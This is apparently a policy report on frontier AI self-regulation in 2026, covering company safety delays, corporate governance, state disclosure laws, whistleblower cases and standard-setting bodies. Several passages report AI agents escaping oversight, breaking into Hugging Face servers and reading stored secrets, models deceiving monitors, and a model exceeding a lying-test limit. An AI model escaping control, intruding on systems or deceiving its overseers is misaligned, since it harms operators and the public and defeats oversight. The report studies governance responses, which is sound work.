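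OpenAI made this costly decision about a finished product because of a test result, as a safety framework is supposed to require. But it had other motives. It was already facing public anger over its agents' break-ins, and a deceptive model that acts outside its task is a worse product. Altman, its chief executive, said at about the same time that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

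Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when a management worried only about investors would probably have avoided it.

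The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay in the start of Anthropic's training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thought this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and its researchers can use any better methods they find once training starts.

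The estimate depends on a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it measures only speed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two days of slower progress. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

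Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A short wait is practical for a company acting alone, but a much longer one is practical only if its rivals must wait too.

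Both companies made some sacrifice for safety but stayed among the leaders. A much better test would be a developer holding back a strong model for many months while a rival took its customers, and nothing close to that is on record so far.

### Does corporate form help?

If shareholders push companies towards carelessness, it might help to give someone else control. The leading AI developers have tried this in different ways.

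Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who choose safety over profit from claims that they breached their duty to shareholders, but it does not require them to choose safety. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests.

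Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On paper, the Trust could therefore replace directors who put revenue first. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, which limits outside investors' influence.

These arrangements do more to shield Anthropic from its shareholders than to protect the public from the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and employees usually own shares. Before the sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty and that the chief executive could break a tie. The vacancy left three directors on each side, so the Trust had temporarily lost its majority.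 The agreement that governs the Trust was also not public. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which has not yet been publicly tested.

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not use it against the staff and investors the company depended on. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation also owns a large stake in that corporation,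 so it has more money to give away when OpenAI does well, and at the time of the reorganisation nearly the same people sat on both boards.

A company's corporate form also does not constrain its rivals. Even a company with no interest in profit might race if it trusts itself more than its competitors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a developer that thinks things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem the worse choice. The reasoning is valid if the estimates are right, but every developer can make the same estimate about itself, and they cannot all be the most careful.

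### Agreements between rivals

The obvious solution is for the developers to slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new models would restrict what customers can buy. A good motive is not a defence in itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

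The law also makes shared rules harder to enforce. King and Lenox attribute the chemical association's having so little control over its members partly to antitrust law, which often prevents an industry from imposing explicit penalties on those who break a collective agreement. The nuclear institute avoided this problem by passing its findings to a regulator with its own powers.

Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle than companies sometimes imply. Rivals can usually share safety research and agree on how to test for a danger, as long as each still makes its own decisions about prices and releases. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could exempt safety agreements. An exemption would need limits, because a pause that protects the public can also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Legal permission also would not make companies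 cooperate. In the game above, each firm still gains 5 by breaking an agreement to be careful.

### Where self-regulation has held

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King later described what effective programmes have in common. They use outside pressure, for example from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. They check compliance impartially, often through third parties, and have forums where members can change the rules. The nuclear example adds two economic conditions: weak competition for customers and a shared fear of a disaster at any one firm.

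| Condition | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care, 1990–96 | DNA screening | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms keep their customers | Mostly | No | No, until funding rules favour approved suppliers | No |
| One firm's disaster would hurt them all | Strongly | Partly, through reputation | Partly | Partly |
| Somebody other than the firm checks | Yes, the institute | No, members assessed themselves | Planned, with test orders | Partly; the accord's auditors have yet to report |
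| Somebody can punish a breach | Yes, a regulator that can close plants | Only by expulsion, which never happened | Planned, mainly for federally funded buyers | Modest fines under state law; none under the accord |

AI companies could meet the third condition on their own by letting inspectors in and publishing the inspectors' findings. They have much less control over the other conditions. No developer can stop its rivals from taking its customers, and a penalty that the industry can waive would be least reliable when the most money was at stake.

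## Does publishing frameworks and incidents let outsiders check them?

Disclosure is a fairly cheap way to let outsiders check on AI companies, and the first remedy that American states have made compulsory. Developers mainly publish safety frameworks, reports on new models and accounts of incidents.

| Document | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the company promises, and how the wording changes | Whether staff follow it |
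| Report issued with a new model | Whether it came out on time, and whether the stated results meet the framework's limits | Whether the tests were hard enough, and whether the company left out any results |
| Incident report | Whether it fits what victims and other witnesses know | Whether the company noticed and reported every incident |

Outsiders can best check whether a company follows its framework when it also publishes its test results. They could accuse xAI of breaking its framework in 2025 because xAI had published both the limit on its lying test and the score that exceeded it. Incident reports are harder to check, because an incident inside a company may have no outside witnesses. Hugging Face could detect that models had broken into its servers, but only OpenAI could report that the same models had also read OpenAI's stored secrets.

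### California's SB 53

In June 2025, a group of experts convened by California's governor found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development (Swift, *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, 2025). The governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that September (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

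The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on large developers, those with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were below the threshold but within a factor of ten of it. These are outside estimates, so the public cannot be sure which models the Act covers. A company with more efficient training methods could also build a leading model that stays below the threshold. The Act requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

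The Act requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the dangers of using models internally.

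The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. These rules would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic could have waited until about three weeks after the release to publish the change.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The Hugging Face intrusion came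 from models being tested internally, which is the kind of use the public gets the least information about.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could discover a theft and have no duty under this provision to tell the state until somebody was hurt. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the intrusion did not qualify as a loss of control under the Act. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially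 increases catastrophic risk.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that breaks its framework, misses a report or makes a banned statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest large developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers have duties under the Act but face no penalty for neglecting them.

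### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both laws use California's computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the New York and California laws minor but meaningful.

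| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure to the state and whistleblowers; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
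| Main addition to the shared model | None | An oversight office | Yearly outside audits |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates, and CSIS compares the deadlines. New York's shorter deadline of three days gives officials a better chance to act during an incident, although a company may not know much by then. California addresses this by letting developers amend their reports later. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research (KPMG, 2026).

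New York's law began as a tougher bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how the governor's amendments brought it closer to California's. CSIS found that the first version protected whistleblowers and required outside evaluations, and that the final text omitted both provisions. CSIS thinks dropping the whistleblower clause was a missed opportunity, because such protections are cheap and researchers consider them highly effective.

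The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the states may lose control of the subject, because SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and the Trump administration wants Congress to pass one.

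### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so the safest framework for the company may be one that is almost impossible to break. Suppose two developers publish these clauses:

- **Company A:** "Before each release, outside experts will make 500 attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon from the model. We will not release it if more than five attempts succeed."
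- **Company B:** "Before each release, we will carry out appropriate testing and ensure that our safeguards are proportionate to the risk."

Both companies then stop after 300 attempts, nine of which succeeded, and release their models anyway. Company A has broken its framework twice, and the attorney general can prove it with two numbers. To win against Company B, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that 300 attempts were not "appropriate" or that the safeguards were not "proportionate", and the company could call experts to argue otherwise. The public faces the same danger from both companies, but only Company A is likely to pay, because it made a clear promise, so its lawyers would probably advise it to copy Company B's wording.

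Legislators knew SB 53 would leave the standard to the companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an agency could send a company's rules back as too weak, but SB 53 gives no official that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, therefore makes it a minimum condition of any federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers should not set the safety standards alone.

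One reply is that the law's first job is to produce evidence. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report with thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and then gives officials ways to verify what they claim. On this view, how detailed the frameworks should be is still an open choice, and California can make it as it puts the law into practice. (One of the authors now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, so the report is well informed but not wholly detached.)

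This is a good defence of starting with a flexible law, but companies would still have an incentive to be vague. California can publish guidance on how detailed frameworks should be and embarrass companies that ignore it, but it would probably need a court ruling or a new law to force Company B to write a clearer clause.

The ban on misleading statements addresses this more directly. If Company B has a vague framework but tells customers that it tests every model exhaustively, the attorney general can compare that claim with its 300 attempts. The company can avoid this by making no strong claims anywhere, but then customers and journalists can see that its rival promises more.

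A clause can also be too detailed. If Company A listed the exact questions its testers would ask, it could train the model to refuse those and little else. A better clause might specify the limit, the number of attempts and who decides, but let the testers choose their methods.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. Disclosure may work less well for AI, because investors who dislike a prospectus can refuse to buy the shares, but reading an AI company's framework gives the public no similar way to avoid the risk that its model will help start a pandemic.

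### What companies may keep secret

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

Some secrecy is necessary, such as withholding the exact questions that got weapons instructions out of a model, which would help a terrorist. But the company initially decides what to remove, and the Act doesn't require anyone to review redactions routinely. A company could use "trade secret" to hide an embarrassing test result, and a reader of the public version couldn't tell.

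Incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will instead publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. Because so few developers meet the Act's definition, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

Officials with legal powers to demand information can see more than the public, but companies may still withhold a great deal from them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

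### Complaints and lawsuits so far

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document it promised, as The Midas Project's complaint in September about OpenAI's missing risk assessments shows. Bonta's suit of 16 November goes beyond missing documents, alleging that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes his newsletter, in which he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

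The complaint's title page cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, the new disclosure law. Those older laws do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The allegations are unproven, but the case shows that a company's public assurances can have legal consequences even where SB 53 does not apply.

Four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) spends much of its opening quoting the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". This is a legitimate use of disclosures, but it gives the companies' lawyers another reason to recommend vague language, since a company that had never described the danger would have given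 the groups less to quote.

### Employees as a source

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents. The public learned of two OpenAI employees' warnings about poor monitoring only because The New York Times saw their emails.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

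An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that a protected report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

But few staff qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that someone has switched off a monitor might not be covered. The engineer can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but only safety staff have SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

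These cases are hard for outsiders to judge. One example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's review of the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals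 to METR.

Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident. All three deny leaking a story about the company's Astra model to the press.

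The letter does not settle who is right. In it, the three confirm that Wang opened the email and that the two men dealt extensively with outsiders, so OpenAI did not make up the whole matter. But the three also write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the rules were "clear". OpenAI could answer this by naming the rule each of them broke, although employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private.

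SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if his account is correct. A safety researcher in his position probably counts as a covered employee, but the Act's list of people to whom staff may report does not include outside evaluators. He would need to show that he also raised a qualifying danger or violation with someone on the list, and that doing so contributed to his dismissal.

The three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Evaluators learn much of what they need by talking to the people who built and tested a model. If those people think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, evaluators may learn much less, even with the access Altman promised.

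## Should industry write the technical standards?

California's law leaves each company to decide what counts as "appropriate" testing. A technical standard could settle this by specifying how to run a test, how to score it and which results are dangerous. Whoever writes the standard would therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

### A standard for one test

One widespread fear is that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers can measure this with an uplift trial, in which two groups of similar people attempt the same task. One group uses the model and the other has only the internet. A standard for such trials would have to settle at least:

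- who counts as a novice, how many take part and how long they have;
- whether they write a plan or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills;
- whether the developer switches off the model's usual refusals;
- who scores the results;
- how large a difference between the groups crosses the threshold.

Suppose 10 per cent of the internet group and 25 per cent of the model group succeed. The model passes if the threshold is a tripling of the success rate, because the rate is only two and a half times as high, but it fails if the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points, because the rate rose by 15.

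The size of the trial matters too. With 20 people in each group, two might succeed in one group and five in the other, and a gap that large would appear by chance about two times in five even if the model were useless. With 200 in each group, the same success rates would produce 20 and 50 successes, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. A company that wanted a reassuring answer could run the small trial and truthfully report no statistically significant uplift.

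The choice of task may matter most. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic scored written plans and found a large benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site instead had 153 novices do laboratory work. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The trials used different models, so they don't contradict each other, and the second is out of date as a guide to current models. But a company that can choose its own task has considerable control over the result.

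The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations vary significantly in cost and strength of evidence. Without a standard, auditors and courts have no agreed way to tell whether a company's trial was good enough. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that the audits OpenAI recommends assume common standards that do not yet exist.

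The American government has started work on this test. On 24 November, NIST announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### Who writes standards now

| Body | Who writes | Position in late 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff and member companies | 18 issue briefs and five technical reports | None |
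| The US government's AI standards centre, part of NIST | Officials, after public comment | Drafts on testing, and ten practices for handling incidents | None |
| ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies | Committees of national delegations, including company experts | A 2023 standard on managing AI, with related guidance | None, unless a law or contract requires it |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Committees of national delegations, including company experts | Late with standards for the EU's AI Act | Following an officially recognised standard creates a presumption of compliance |
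| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts | Final since July 2025 | Optional, but the Act behind it is binding |

The Frontier Model Forum is closest to the companies. To join, a firm must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of safety work, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Its output is useful but tentative. Eight of the 18 briefs listed in its *Publications* up to July 2026 have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles.

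The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of the same name describes it as industry's main point of contact in government. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

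NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued in October 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises the operator's controls. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which California's definition of lost control does not.

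ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how it corrects mistakes. Outside certifiers can check a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

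CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than for catastrophic dangers from frontier models. The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public enquiry until October 2025. The EU has since postponed the duties the standards were meant to support, moving them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

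### The European code

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed set of rules for frontier models that companies did not write. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on successive drafts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act.

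The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and report on each model before releasing it in Europe. They must also use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

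A company commits an offence if it breaks the Act, but not if it breaks the code alone. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above California's $1 million per violation. A company that hasn't signed the code must show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

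Each signatory still defines its own risk levels and states which it considers acceptable. The AI Office can challenge those judgments, which no Californian official can do in advance, but the code sets no common pass mark for a test like the uplift trial.

### The case for industry authors

Supporters of industry authorship argue that most of the people who know how to draw out a model's full abilities work for the companies that build such models. Khan, who criticises OpenAI's blueprint at length, accepts this and adds that the government also lacks the necessary access to models. Someone who has never run an uplift trial might write a rule that requires a useless one.

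Companies also argue that they can move faster than government. Khan gives an example that supports this argument. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents must be reported.

Braithwaite argued that companies would be more committed to rules they had written themselves, since they could not dismiss the rules as the work of ignorant outsiders. Common standards also save money. OpenAI's blueprint calls for standards that would let one audit serve several jurisdictions, so that developers would not have to prove the same thing repeatedly in different formats.

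American policy has long favoured industry-led standards. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, and a NIST report on AI refers to the country's "private sector-led approach". Britain is also cautious about imposing standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to mandate requirements, and offers the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort.

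The argument from knowledge is the best of these. The evidence on speed is mixed, because independent experts finished the European code in about ten months, while CEN and CENELEC, whose committees include many company employees, missed their deadline by a wide margin. Companies' willingness to follow a standard matters little if they are willing only because it requires what they already do.

### What capture means and how to prove it

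The main objection is capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule moves $100 million from 100 million people to five companies. Each person loses only $1 and has no reason to spend an hour opposing it, while each company gains $20 million and would rationally spend much of it on lobbyists. Stigler thought industries particularly wanted rules that keep out new competitors.

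The theory explains why capture is likely, but it makes accusations of capture too easy, because almost any rule that a company likes could look like the result of capture. This includes the DNA screening law, which careful suppliers and independent scientists both support.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that the rule moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry pushed for this change effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, from weak capture, where the rule still helps but less than it should. They call capture corrosive when an industry uses its influence to weaken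 or remove rules.

To serve the public interest, AI standards should arguably require tests that are hard to fool, cover every dangerous model and leave evidence that outsiders can check.

### Applying the test

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts were mostly concerned about corrosive capture, which leaves rules weak or absent. Their opinions are a good guide to where capture might occur, but cannot show that any particular rule changed.

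Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent came from civil society. This gives companies an opportunity to weaken the standards. To show that they had done so, somebody would have to compare successive drafts and trace any weakening to company proposals.

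There is some evidence of regulatory capture in the AI Act itself. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, arguing that systems like its GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. The later text of the Act omitted wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The change matched OpenAI's request, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar things, and the final Act put separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI may have exchanged one burden for another that fits the danger better, so this was at most weak capture.

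The same is probably true of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers had attended special workshops with the lead drafters, while other participants had much less access. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a new draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Still, the finished safety chapter was strict enough for Meta to reject the code, and the public is better off with the code than without it.

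Companies and their executives have also spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donors clearly want to influence policy, but they disagree about the direction, and election spending is only distantly related to the details of a technical standard.

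### The private rulebook of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, officials met AI companies at the White House to settle how the voluntary review of new models, ordered in June, would work. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported the main provisions from people familiar with them. A developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The scheme covers closed models with leading abilities that pose a national security risk, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify. Nolan's source said the key terms had no clear definition.

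Only a handful of companies took part when officials discussed the framework. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stigler described this kind of barrier to competitors. But Nolan also reports the opposite view, that leaving open-weight models out of the framework spares their developers an obstacle. Either way, the exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, since it would leave out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington.

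The known terms do not look like what the large companies would have asked for. During a review, a developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model, which could seriously hamper a company that uses its newest model for research. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had publicly asked for "defined criteria" and timelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), but the framework seems to lack the definitions.

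The evidence doesn't establish capture here, but outsiders can't rule it out because of the secrecy. Nobody can show that a rule moved towards the industry's position without seeing the rule or its earlier drafts. Americans for Responsible Innovation said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Some details of the tests may need to stay secret for security reasons, but the criteria for inclusion and the record of who proposed them mostly don't.

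### A standards authority without a government

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to start the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan is based on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, but that the new authority's enforcement powers remain undefined.

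The comparison with FINRA leaves out the most important part, government oversight. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules, and most brokers must belong to FINRA by law. The AI companies plan to operate without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

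This case fits Carpenter and Moss's test best of all the cases here. The plan lost its public supervisor, which moved it away from the public interest as defined above, and industry leaders had openly worked against the earlier version. If this was capture, it was corrosive, and the companies responsible were not the ones now writing the standards. The causal link is still uncertain because the account relies on anonymous sources, and Stan says only that the draft order did not win enough support within the administration.

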